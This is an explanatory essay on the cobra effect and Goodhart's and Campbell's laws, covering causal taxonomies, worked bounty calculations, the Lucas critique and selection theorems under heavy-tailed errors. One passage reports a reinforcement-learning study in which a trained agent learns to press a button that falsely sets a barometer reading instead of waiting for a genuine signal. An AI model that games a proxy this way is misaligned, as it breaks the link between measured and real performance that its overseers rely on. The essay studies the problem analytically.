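# The Cobra Effect: How Incentives Lead People to Raise a Metric Through a Cause the Regulator Left Out

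## What the cobra effect is

The cobra effect takes its name from a story about colonial India. To reduce the number of cobras, the British authorities offered a reward for every dead one, so people began to breed cobras for the reward. When officials found out and cancelled it, the breeders released their now worthless snakes, leaving more cobras than before. Historians have not confirmed the story. Bounties on snakes did exist, but *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, an investigation by the Indian snake-rescue group Friends of Snakes Society, found no contemporary record of a breeding operation.

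Whether or not the story from India is accurate, people report the same kind of failure in schools and police departments. Someone rewards people for reaching a number, and they reach it without achieving the result it was supposed to indicate.

### Regulator, agent, goal and metric

The *regulator* is whoever sets the measure and the reward. In the story it is the colonial government, but it can also be a manager or the designer of a computer system. The *agent* is whoever responds to the reward and has its own aims, such as a villager who wants money and has no particular stake in the government's snake policy. The *goal* is what the regulator wants, which here is fewer wild cobras and ultimately fewer deaths from snakebite. The *metric* is the measured quantity that stands in for the goal, here the number of dead cobras people bring to a government office. The *incentive* ties the agent's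 interests to the metric, here through a payment for each dead cobra.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) describes a system with a set S of possible states. The goal is a function G that gives each state s a number, G(s), for how good the regulator considers that state. The metric is another function, M, which gives each state a number M(s). A regulator with complete knowledge would use G, but real regulators lack that knowledge and have to use M instead, for instance by accepting every state in which M(s) reaches some threshold c.

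For the cobras, measuring G(s) would require a census of living snakes in fields and under floors, which nobody could take. Even deaths from snakebite were hard to count. In 1878 Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official at the India Office, put them above 20,000 a year but called the returns "very imperfect", as the Friends of Snakes Society recounts. Any clerk can count carcasses, though. Someone also brings in each carcass, and the government can pay that person, but it can't easily credit one villager with a share of a general decline in snakes.

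The number of dead cobras can be a reasonable choice of metric. Before the bounty, a dead cobra was presumably one that somebody had killed in the wild, so more dead cobras would have meant fewer live ones. But that was when nobody was paying for dead cobras, and the relationship may not hold once somebody does.

Manheim and Garrabrant treat the incentive as giving the agent a new goal, raising the metric, on top of its existing ones. The agent does not adopt the regulator's goal. If the villager reduces the number of wild cobras by hunting them, it is because hunting happens to be the easiest way to get a carcass.

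### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and psychologists had noticed the general problem well before it was called the cobra effect. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets. They wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so each tried to manage the money supply instead. Each chose the definition of money that had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the turmoil of 1973–74 could account for some of that. But according to the first-person account in *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for exactly the measures of money that the banks had chosen as targets.

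At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any stable pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when an authority starts to use it for control. He meant it as "a humorous, throwaway line", based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis.

The remark concerns what happens to a relationship between two quantities when an authority tries to use it for control. It applies even when nobody is offered a reward or cheats. The economist G. R. Steele illustrates this with wedding rings in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (1999). Ring sales in April go along with weddings in June and, let us suppose, with births a year or so later. The correlation is real, but a government that tried to slow population growth by restricting ring sales would fail, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. The correlation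 held only under the customs and policies in force when the data were collected.

Steele notes that this is close to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated under one policy cannot predict what another policy will do. Lucas offered forecasters a remedy, which was to build people's likely reactions into the model, but Goodhart's line offers none. *Goodhart’s law*, his own later account, adds a point that the Lucas critique leaves aside. Authorities who have set a target also want to be seen to meet it, and may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others to claim success.

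Others then applied the remark outside monetary policy. Keith Hoskin extended it to accountability in general in 1996. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, discussing examination results in a paper on audit in British universities, gave it the form most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is about the quality of a single measure used as a target, whereas Goodhart's was about a relationship between two quantities used for control. *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers, goes further and leaves out the target, defining the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour. Manheim and Garrabrant suspect that the term has been stretched until its meaning is ambiguous. The older sense, that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody uses it for control, is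 the useful one here.

The psychologist Donald T. Campbell reached a similar conclusion while surveying methods for finding out whether social programmes work. Towards the end of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he proposed what he called "pessimistic laws (at least for the U.S. scene)". The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Later writers treat these as a single law, but an indicator can be corrupted without corrupting the activity it measures, and vice versa.

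Campbell admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal". One of his examples was Chicago, where vote counts were protected far more carefully than the census, yet people trusted only the census. Campbell thought they were right. Votes had always decided who got jobs and money, but hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions, so hardly anyone had bothered to corrupt it. To show that a metric can also damage the activity it measures, he used police departments under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solve. Drawing on Jerome Skolnick's study of policing, he described how burglars caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. The confessions raised the clearance rate, but they made it less accurate and undermined justice.

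Campbell's law has since become part of the dispute over school testing. The education writer Diane Ravitch (2012) uses it to explain why high-stakes tests promote cheating, a narrower curriculum and teaching to the test. This is close to Campbell's own claim that test scores lose their value as indicators once they become the goal of teaching. Opponents of standardized tests often treat the law as a reason to give up test-based accountability. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, objects that Campbell considered the measurement of progress essential. Campbell's 1976 paper supports this objection. He wrote that achievement tests may well be valuable under ordinary teaching, and he wanted outside evaluators to act as watchdogs and researchers to study why a few indicators, such as the cost-of-living index, had stayed relatively uncorrupted.

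### Siebert's term and its two meanings

The German economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in 2001 as the title of a book about mistakes in economic policy, *Der Kobra-Effekt* (revised edition 2002). He used it for what Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, calls "solutions that end up making problems worse". According to Heissenberger (2013), in a magazine article also titled *Der Kobra-Effekt*, Siebert was criticizing the German welfare state, which deducted even the smallest earnings from a family's benefits. Unskilled unemployed people with children could end up with less money by taking a job, so a system meant to support them also kept them out of work.

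The Friends of Snakes Society wants economists to drop the name "cobra effect", arguing that it keeps alive a colonial caricature of Indians as cunning opportunists. Michael Vann, a historian of colonial Vietnam, told the Freakonomics podcast in 2012 that he would prefer "the rat effect", after a rat bounty in Hanoi that he had found in the archives. The objection to the history seems sound, but the name has stuck, and the idea does not depend on the cobra story.

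Siebert's meaning is also the popular one. On the same Freakonomics episode, the finance professor Vikas Mehrotra defined a cobra effect as a well-intended scheme that "makes the problem actually worse". This defines the effect by its outcome, so a well-intended policy counts if it made the problem worse, however it did so. Economists already use the term *perverse incentive* for any incentive whose results run against its designer's purpose.

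Manheim and Garrabrant use the term more narrowly. They start from what they call a Goodhart effect, in which someone's attempt to change a metric destroys the statistical relationship between the metric and the goal. They sort these effects into four kinds. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, illustrates them using height as a proxy for basketball skill.

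- *Regressional*: a metric contains noise as well as the goal, so choosing the highest score means choosing noise too. A random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who in the example stands 6'3".
- *Extremal*: the relationship fails at extreme values. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal*: somebody acts on a correlation that doesn't run the way they suppose, like a person who takes up basketball in order to grow.
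- *Adversarial*: another party, with aims of its own, spoils the metric. Hopeful players lie about their height.

The cobra effect is the adversarial case in which the regulator itself gives the other party a reason to care about the metric. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call the "normal" cobra effect, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator's model omits or treats as constant, and changes that cause to raise the metric. They label this cause Y; a plainer name is *ignored cause*. The word "normal" distinguishes this from a variant in which the agent only selects harder on the metric and leaves its causes alone. In the bounty story, Y is the number of cobras that people raise in captivity. Officials had in effect assumed that this number was zero, and once it was not, they could no longer infer much about the snakes in the fields from the pile of carcasses.

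The story fits both meanings, at different moments. Breeding cobras is enough for Manheim and Garrabrant's narrower meaning. It raises the count of dead cobras through a cause the officials ignored, so the count stops tracking the wild population. The wild population need not have grown at this point, though the government is paying for nothing. Siebert's meaning requires the problem to get worse, which happens only later, when the reward ends and the breeders release their snakes. If the officials had kept paying forever, there would still have been a cobra effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, but possibly not in Siebert's.

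A policy can also make a problem worse without rewarding a metric. Mexico City tried to reduce congestion by barring cars from the road on certain days according to their licence plates. Many residents bought a second car with a different plate, often an older and less efficient one, and Freakonomics reports that total driving went up. This is a cobra effect in the popular sense because the problem got worse. The planners had also left the number of cars a household would own out of their model. But drivers were getting round a prohibition rather than raising a metric the city rewarded, so no such metric lost its connection with the goal.

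In the reverse case, the metric becomes useless but the problem it was meant to help solve gets no worse. Suppose a school programme is judged by how much pupils' scores rise between a test at the beginning and a test at the end. Campbell passes on rumours that some American programmes gave the first test in a way designed to keep scores low. If a pupil who would ordinarily get 50 gets 40 on a badly run first test and 55 at the end, the recorded gain is 15 points but the real gain is 5. The organizers had assumed that the conditions of the first test were constant. When the staff changed them, the gain stopped measuring what the pupils had learned, but the pupils still learned as much as they would have anyway.

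From here on, "cobra effect" has the narrower meaning, and "perverse incentive" covers the wider class. A cobra effect is in some ways harder to establish than a perverse incentive. Showing that a policy backfired only requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the policy, though this is already difficult. To show a cobra effect, one has to find Y, show that agents changed it because of the reward, and know enough about the regulator's thinking to say that Y was missing from it. The last condition is hard to meet because regulators seldom write down what they assume is constant.

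## How an ignored cause lets an agent raise the metric

Manheim and Garrabrant draw the normal cobra effect as a diagram with one arrow from Goal to Metric and another from Y to Metric. An arrow means that changing the thing at its tail changes the thing at its head. No arrow joins Goal and Y. In the bounty story, killing more cobras, wild or captive, raises the count of carcasses, but killing captive cobras doesn't change the wild population.

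The regulator starts with a simpler diagram, in which the goal is the metric's only cause. The regulator left out Y because it was "unobserved or constant" when the diagram was drawn. As long as hardly anyone keeps cobras, the simpler diagram fits the records as well as the full one.

The reward then adds the metric to the agent's existing aims, which Manheim and Garrabrant write as:

Gₐᵣ = Gₐ₀ + Mᵣ

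G is a goal and M a metric, as before. The subscript a stands for the agent and r for the regulator. Gₐ₀ is the agent's goal before the regulator offers a reward, Mᵣ is the regulator's metric, and Gₐᵣ is the agent's goal once a reward depends on that metric. The formula has no term for the size of the reward. If the government pays a bounty of b for each carcass, the natural way to include it is Gₐ₀ + b × Mᵣ.

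The sum includes the agent's old goal Gₐ₀ but not the regulator's goal, so the agent tries to raise the metric while giving up as little as possible of his time, money and anything else he already cares about. He changes Y if that is the way to do it.

Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as metric manipulation by the agent, who changes the metric without changing the goal. They add that an agent can also produce a cobra effect by acting on a shared cause of the goal and the metric, or on a step between the two. They illustrate a shared cause with two tests on which pupils' scores are correlated. If a teacher drills general test-taking skills, both scores may rise, but pupils no longer differ in those skills, which were one reason the scores were correlated. Each score then predicts the other less well, though the pupils may still be better off.

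### Selection and intervention

An omitted cause does limited damage until somebody acts on it. This part of Manheim and Garrabrant's paper gets less attention than the cobra story, but the mechanism depends on it. They model a metric with an extra cause as

Metric ~ normal(Y + Goal, σ²)

which means that the metric is a random draw from a bell curve centred on the sum of Y and the goal, with σ² measuring the spread of the remaining error. (They call the extra cause X at this point and Y later.) If the regulator only picks among existing cases, Y is one more source of error.

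Suppose the number of wild cobras killed varies across districts with a standard deviation of 10, and clerks' counting errors also have a standard deviation of 10. The two are independent and normally distributed. A district that reports 20 more carcasses than average has then, on average, killed 10 more wild cobras, and counting errors account for the other 10. Now suppose the count also includes captive cobras, whose deaths vary across districts for reasons unrelated to any reward. If the variance of these deaths is 200, twice that of the wild kills, a report of 20 extra carcasses means only 5 extra wild cobras on average. The count now predicts wild kills less well, but a government that picks the districts with the highest counts will still tend to pick those that kill more wild cobras.

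If a district instead adds 20 captive cobras to its pile to be picked, its count goes up by 20, but it has killed no more wild cobras than before. Although selecting districts by their count found ones where the goal was probably higher, raising the count through Y has no effect on the goal.

*Constructing Goodhart*, an essay on how to build a formal example of the problem, similarly concludes that maximizing a proxy is still the best policy if the proxy is the true goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size. For optimizing to make things worse, something else must be wrong, which the essay traces to the other variables in the causal diagram. It uses the old story of Soviet nail factories judged by the number of nails they made. Adding machines raises the number without changing the size or strength of each nail, so the number is a good guide to how many machines to install. Using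 a smaller mould also raises the number, but it makes the nails smaller, and past some point they are useless.

The essay adds that a factory has usually made all the easy improvements already, so more of one thing means less of another. A villager with a fixed number of working hours faces much the same tradeoff. Breeding cobras takes time he could have spent catching wild ones, even though it doesn't put any wild cobras back in the fields.

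In an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant gives a test for telling causal failures from other kinds. A causal failure disappears if one samples cases where the proxy is already high instead of raising it. For example, a programmer who picks among finished algorithms by their scores on test inputs does not change how well any of them works, so a causal failure cannot arise.

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) gives the example of a dog in Scotland that must decide whether to wear its coat on a walk. High air pressure brings sunshine 90% of the time, and low pressure brings rain 90% of the time. The dog can't observe the pressure, but the house has a barometer that reads it correctly 90% of the time. The barometer also has a button that sets the reading to high. If high and low pressure are equally common and nobody has pressed the button, a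 high reading means an 82% chance of sun. After the dog presses the button, the reading is high whatever the pressure, so the chance of sun is 50%, the same as with no barometer.

Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms on this problem, and each behaved the same way in all ten of its runs. One learned to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat. The other learned to wait for a high reading it had not caused, and its average reward was about twice as high. Ashton suggests the difference arose because the first algorithm learned from stored experience that didn't record whether the button had been pressed, so it grouped high readings caused by the pressure with those caused by the button.

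The dog fools only itself, but in a cobra effect someone else can raise the reading, and the regulator pays that person for high readings. Breeding also differs from the button because it adds to the count without erasing what was there, so cobras from the fields still register. If officials knew that every villager had brought in exactly 200 captive snakes, they could subtract them and use the remaining count, but they don't know that they need to subtract any.

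A regulator can also cause this kind of failure without an agent. Manheim's follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, describes a government that has birds killed because they eat crops, even though the birds also eat other pests. According to Manheim, a mistaken causal diagram leads only to the milder kinds of error as long as nobody acts in a way that changes the causal relationships. A regulator can therefore hold a wrong model for years without harm.

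### Why earlier records give no warning

Suppose the true relationship is M = aG + cY + error, where a and c are the sizes of the two effects. If nobody bred cobras before the bounty, Y is zero in every record, so cY is zero whatever c is. The records would look the same whether captive cobras had no effect on the count or each one added a carcass. If Y had always been 5, 5c would be part of the constant that the statistician fits along with a, and nobody could work out c from that either. Another hundred years of records with the same Y would not help. The fit may still be excellent without Y, because Y never changed.

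The economist Trygve Haavelmo distinguished between a factor's "potential" influence, which is how much difference it would make if it changed, and its "factual" influence, which is how much difference it did make in a particular set of data. *The Problem of Passive Observation* (2010) reconstructs this distinction as a way of thinking about measurement when nobody can run an experiment. Before the bounty, cobra breeding had a large potential influence on the number of carcasses and a factual influence of about zero.

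An unobserved Y is therefore easier for the regulator to notice if it varies than if it has always been constant. Variation in Y shows up as scatter in the metric, and a careful official might wonder why two districts with similar snake populations report such different numbers. A Y that has never varied produces no such differences.

The Lucas critique applies the same reasoning to national economies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas objected to how economists used large statistical models to compare policies. Such a model predicts next year's economy from its present state, the government's policy, random shocks and a set of fixed parameters θ estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, the economist puts it into the model and leaves θ unchanged. But θ summarizes how people decide to spend, invest and set prices, and those decisions depend partly on what they expect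 the government to do. Lucas therefore replaces θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule the government follows, so that the parameters can change when the rule does.

One of his examples has the same structure as the cobra problem. Producers supply more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each partly mistakes general inflation for a rise in the price of his own goods. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a per cent. Over a period when everyone expects 2% inflation, output is 1% above trend in a year of 4% inflation and 1% below trend in a year with none. An economist who plots these years finds a straight line and may conclude that steady inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above trend. But once people expect 6%, output returns to trend. Expected inflation affected output all along, but it had not varied, so its effect was included in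 the line's constant term.

The errors can be large. Lucas looked at estimates of how a tax credit affects business investment, which assumed that firms would treat any credit as permanent. If firms know that a credit will soon end, they have a reason to buy sooner. Assuming a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, Lucas calculated that a frequent but short-lived credit could have about seven times the effect of a permanent one.

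Lucas's argument covers more than cobra effects, since his firms are not trying to raise a number that the government pays for. His remedy also works less well for cobra effects. He thought that economists could forecast responses to a policy if the government followed a clear rule that people understood, and if past data showed how behaviour had changed with the rule. He wrote that policy makers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". A bounty already meets the first condition, since it only works if people know the price. But an official can't infer from this that some villagers can breed snakes, and past data will show it only if an earlier bounty was high enough to make somebody try.

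### A worked example

Suppose the government pays a bounty of 2 for each cobra carcass, and a villager has 100 hours to spend. He can catch one wild cobra an hour by hunting, or produce three an hour by breeding them after paying 60 to set up. The 60 covers pens and a few breeding snakes, which he buys from a snake charmer rather than taking them from the fields.

| 100 hours spent on | Carcasses | Wild cobras removed | Bounty received | Set-up cost | Net earnings |
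|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Breeding | 300 | 0 | 600 | 60 | 540 |

The agent breeds cobras instead of hunting them. The metric is three times what it would have been if he had hunted, so the government pays three times as much, but there are as many wild cobras as before. He gains nothing by dividing his time between the two, because once he has paid for the pens, he earns 6 for each hour of breeding and 2 for each hour of hunting.

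At a lower bounty he would have hunted. With a bounty of b, hunting earns 100b and breeding earns 300b − 60, and these are equal when b is 0.30. Below that bounty he kills wild cobras, and above it he breeds cobras instead of hunting wild ones. An official could correctly observe that a bounty of 0.20 worked and wrongly infer that a bounty of 2 would work ten times as well. Even a cautious pilot scheme at 0.10 and then 0.20 would have found no breeding.

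The threshold also falls as the policy succeeds. If hunting thins out the wild cobras until an hour's work catches only half a snake, 100 hours of hunting earn 50b, and breeding pays more at any bounty above 0.24. At a bounty of 0.27, villagers hunt at first because 100 hours of hunting earn 27 and 100 hours of breeding would earn 21. Once cobras are scarce, hunting earns only 13.50, so a villager with another 100 hours to spend will breed cobras instead, even though the bounty and the rules haven't changed.

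So far the villager has had nothing else to do with his time, but his old goal, Gₐ₀, gives him an alternative. If he can earn 0.50 an hour on his farm, he won't hunt for less than that, but breeding becomes more profitable than farming at a bounty of about 0.37. As the government raises the bounty, he switches straight from farming to breeding, and no bounty will get him to hunt.

Villagers also differ in how much it costs them to start breeding. Suppose his neighbour has nowhere to put pens and would need to spend 500 to set up. At a bounty of 2, breeding would earn her only 100, so she hunts and earns 200. She brings in 100 carcasses and he brings in 300. If officials use carcasses to identify the best hunters, they will choose him, although he caught no wild cobras. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), which deals with people who change their behaviour to get a better result from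 an algorithm, cites a general result from Frankel and Kartik (2019). When people face different costs of manipulation and nobody can observe those costs, their behaviour becomes a muddled guide to what they are like. In this village, the effect is strong enough to reverse the relationship between carcasses and wild cobras killed.

The government finds out and cancels the bounty while the villager has another 150 live cobras in his pens. They no longer earn him anything and still need feeding, so he releases them. Ignoring the neighbour's catch and natural births and deaths, a wild population that started at 1,000 is now 1,150. If he had hunted instead, it would be 900. An official who knew only that he had handed in 300 carcasses, and who still assumed that each carcass meant one fewer wild cobra, would have estimated 700.

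Whether breeders release their cobras depends on how the government ends the scheme. The government could have bought the last 150 carcasses for 300 and left the wild population at 1,000, although a breeder who expected this would have filled his pens with cobras first.

### When the effect occurs

Four conditions have to hold in the example, and changing any one of them can remove the effect.

The ignored cause, Y, has to affect the metric. If the government had paid the village for a fall in snakebites, villagers would have earned nothing by keeping cobras securely in pens. Choosing a metric that Y doesn't affect is the most thorough solution, but the regulator then faces the problem of measuring something closer to the goal again.

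The agent has to be able to change Y. If cobras had not bred in captivity, the official's simple model would have kept working, and he would never have learned that it was incomplete.

Changing Y must also involve a smaller sacrifice, for each unit of the metric, than serving the goal. The sacrifice is measured by everything in the agent's old goal, including money, time and any dislike of cheating or of snakes near the house. A villager who wants the wild cobras gone for his own reasons values each one he catches beyond the bounty. At a bounty of 2, he would have to value each at more than 3.40 before he preferred hunting to breeding. Most people would rather have fewer cobras about, but a villager is unlikely to value each catch that highly when it mostly protects his neighbours.

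The last condition is that the regulator doesn't check Y, or checks it too seldom. Suppose an inspector recognizes a batch of captive cobras with probability q and refuses to pay for it, with no further penalty. Breeding then earns 300b(1 − q) − 60 on average. At a bounty of 2, the inspector has to catch about 57% of batches before the villager goes back to hunting. At a bounty of 0.50, catching 27% is enough. A higher bounty therefore requires more inspection, but a government that raises the bounty because the scheme seems to be going well may not add inspectors.

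*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests that one can sometimes keep the metric secret from human adversaries, as when a manager does not tell employees which figures will count. Secrecy may work for choosing among people after they have acted, but it does not work for a bounty, because villagers have to know about the reward before it can motivate them to hunt cobras.

### What "ignored" means

The fourth condition is different from the regulator ignoring Y, though the two are easy to confuse. An official may fail to check something because he never thought of it, because he assumed it would not change, or because checking costs too much.

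If the official never thought of breeding, the case clearly fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. The definition also covers an official who knew that a few snake charmers kept cobras but assumed the number would stay small, because he knew about Y but treated it as a constant. This second case may well be more common. People in a district full of snakes would know that cobras can reproduce, but the official didn't consider that people would breed them once he was paying.

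*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (Mateusz, 2025) sorts failures by which part of a causal diagram somebody got wrong: which variables it contains and how they connect, the formulas that link them, or the probabilities of the random parts. The post sets out ideas from a colleague at the research group Convergence Analysis. An official who never thought of breeding has left out a variable, while one who assumed that breeding would stay rare has the right variables but the wrong probabilities. Mateusz also separates diagrams that were wrong from the start, diagrams that went out of date, and diagrams that would have stayed accurate if the person using them had not acted. In the last case, the action seems to break the causal structure, but its effects have actually travelled through something the diagram left out.

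Mateusz classes adversarial failures with the diagrams that went out of date, where the world changes between learning and acting. This classification seems wrong for the cobra effect. Villagers started breeding cobras because of the bounty, so the official's use of his model caused it to fail.

When an official knows about breeding but doesn't measure it, whether the word "unobserved" in the definition applies depends on what he expects when he sets the bounty. If he expects some people to breed cobras, calculates that inspectors would cost more than the fraud, and pays anyway, then breeding is part of his model and he has decided to tolerate it, so this is not a cobra effect. If he knows that breeding is possible but has no figures, and sets the bounty as if no one would breed cobras, then he has treated Y as constant, and it is a cobra effect. The villager's actions and the carcasses are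 the same in both cases, so only the official's beliefs when he set the price distinguish them.

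## How this differs from gaming a known target

If an official expects some villagers to breed cobras and pays the bounty anyway, the breeders are *gaming a known target*. They raise the metric through a cause he already knows about, without doing what he wants. Only his beliefs distinguish this from a cobra effect, so the two may seem to differ only in name. To judge whether they do, one can compare the cobra effect with the most similar phenomena by asking who acts, what the regulator knew beforehand, and whether anyone changes a cause of the metric or only picks among existing cases.

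### A regulator who changes the metric

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters pupils' test scores. The scores rise although the pupils have learned nothing more, and nobody can use them any longer to see who has learned what. If the teacher set the test to find out what the pupils know, the teacher is the regulator and there is no agent. But if a school authority set the test and pays teachers by results, the teacher is an agent and the case belongs in a different category.

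A regulator can do this damage even with a completely accurate model, because the regulator's own action causes the harm. The teacher, for example, knows what altering a score does. In other cases the regulator hasn't thought ahead, like a planner who uses wind-speed records to site windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind.

Most regulators also answer to somebody. A district officer who writes 300 in the ledger when villagers brought 100 carcasses has falsified his own count. If his superiors promote officers by that count, he is their agent too, and he has produced a cobra effect only if they had not considered that officers might invent carcasses. Either way, the obvious remedy is to have someone else count.

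### Campbell's law without a reward

Manheim and Garrabrant use Campbell's name for a case in which the regulator pays nobody. An agent knows that the regulator will choose among cases by some metric, and makes a choice of his own first, so that the regulator's choice ends up serving him. Their model has two lines:

Mᵣ = Gᵣ + X

Mₐ = Gₐ × X

Mᵣ and Gᵣ are the regulator's metric and goal, and Mₐ and Gₐ are the agent's. X is whatever else affects the regulator's metric. The agent chooses his metric after seeing the regulator's, and includes X in it.

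Suppose an employer hires by test score, which both skill and coaching raise. A recruitment agency draws up the shortlist and wants its director's friends to get the jobs. There are 800 applicants, 100 for each combination of skilled or unskilled, coached or uncoached, and friend or stranger. The agency shortlists the coached friends and the uncoached strangers. Half of the 400 people on the list are friends, the same share as among all applicants, so the list looks fair. The employer then hires the 100 people with the highest scores, who are all skilled and coached, and therefore all friends.

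The employer has lost nothing in skill here, only control over who benefits. In a more realistic version, where coaching varies by degrees, the agency's rule also favours people with unusually much or unusually little of it. Coaching then accounts for more of the differences in scores, and the score becomes a worse guide to skill. (Manheim and Garrabrant write that if X is normally distributed, the agent's goal and metric are uncorrelated until the regulator selects. Strictly, X must also average zero, as it does in this example.)

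The agency coached nobody, and the employer may have known all about coaching. In a footnote, Manheim and Garrabrant say that agents could get the same effect by changing causes instead, such as by coaching their friends, and that it is unclear whether the difference is critical. The effect on who gets hired does seem to be the same, but the difference matters for detection. An employer can expose the agency's selection by comparing the shortlist with the full list of applicants, but if the agency has coached its friends, their scores on the full list are already inflated.

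### Pushing harder on an imperfect metric

In the *non-causal cobra effect*, a reward gives the agent the same new goal as in the normal kind, but the agent responds differently. For example, if a basketball club pays a scout by the height of the players he finds, he searches more widely and turns down more short players than the club would have, without making anyone taller. The club already knew that height was an imperfect guide to ability.

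How much this harms the club depends on the errors in the metric. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error that is independent of G in most of their results. They then examine the correlation between M and G among only the cases with the highest M. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation falls to zero, so that more selection is useless, and a strong one if the correlation turns negative, so that more selection does harm.

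Whether the correlation between score and goal disappears among the chosen cases depends on how common very large errors are. When both goal and error follow bell curves, the correlation shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. With an exponential error and a goal between 0 and 1, it reaches zero and stays there. This is because the expected amount by which an exponential error exceeds a threshold is the same however high the threshold is, so past a certain point a higher score gives no more information about the goal. If the error averages 0.1, the average goal among the chosen cases levels off near 0.9, which is still close to the maximum of 1.

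Harm appears when the error follows a power law, which makes enormous errors rare but far more common than under a bell curve. For example, the goal might lie between 0 and 1, with an error whose density falls as x to the power −3.5. Among cases with a metric of at least 10, those with the worst goal, 0, have an average metric of about 16.7, while those with the best goal, 1, have an average of 16. A higher metric in this group is therefore a sign of a worse case. As selection gets stricter, the average goal first rises and then drops back to what a random draw would give.

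For errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no smaller a fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal across all cases. Even at a correlation as high as 0.9, that limit is about half of the candidates. At 0.99 it is 14%, and selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors were normal instead, the limit under their corresponding rule for a correlation of 0.99 would be roughly two cases in 100 billion.

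A metric can remain reliable at high scores if the goal has a heavy tail. When extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, the highest scores mostly belong to cases that are exceptional on the goal itself, and the correlation between the metric and the goal approaches 1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a fourth outcome and drop the assumption that error and goal are independent. When both are normally distributed, the correlation between the metric and the goal vanishes among the top cases, but the goal keeps rising. They call this benign because a regulator who wants a high goal value still gets one. If the goal has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1, raising the cut-off on the metric by 10 raises the average goal among the cases above it by about 8. With a covariance of −1 between them, the average rises by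 10, because the error now tends to be lower when the goal is higher, so a case needs more of the goal to reach the same score.

They also construct a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest, and strict selection then drives the goal down to its minimum. A lighter tail makes this happen faster. With a tail parameter of 3, doubling the cut-off divides the average goal by 4, and with the lighter tail of parameter 4, it divides it by 8. So a regulator needs to know how the error is related to the goal, as well as how heavy the error's tail is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that when the error and the goal depend on each other, the average goal can fall without limit.

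Researchers do not yet know how often real metrics have such errors, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer one simulation, which they describe as suggestive. In it, a recommendation algorithm shows a user items over 100 rounds, and the user's stated taste drifts towards whatever they have already seen. The test used to choose an algorithm badly underestimates this drift. Test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms, but the algorithm with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true score of 986. The highest true score among the candidates was 56,539.

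All of these theorems concern a fixed pool of cases. The basketball club could use them to judge how far to trust its scout, but they don't help a bounty office guard against villagers who add captive cobras to the pile.

### Effort moved among known tasks

Economists have long studied agents who do change causes, under a regulator who knows what those causes are. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employer could measure some of their output. One of their examples is a teacher who can spend time on basic skills, which standardized tests measure, or on higher-order thinking, which they don't. The employer knows that both matter. In the model, the best rate of pay per unit of measured basic skills is

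α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more of each kind of teaching is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much doing one makes the other harder. σ₁² is the noise in the test, and r is the teacher's aversion to risk. The formula assumes that she teaches some higher-order thinking without being paid extra for it.

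The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured, higher-order teaching the teacher gives up for each extra unit of measured, basic-skills teaching. Suppose it is 0.5, an hour of either kind is worth 10, and the test has no noise. The employer should then pay a rate of 5, because each extra hour of basic-skills teaching adds 10 but takes half an hour away from higher-order teaching, which loses 5. If higher-order teaching is worth 20 an hour, the right rate is zero, and if it is worth more, the rate is negative. Noise lowers a positive rate further. If C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ₁² all equal 1, the rate of 5 falls to about 2.9.

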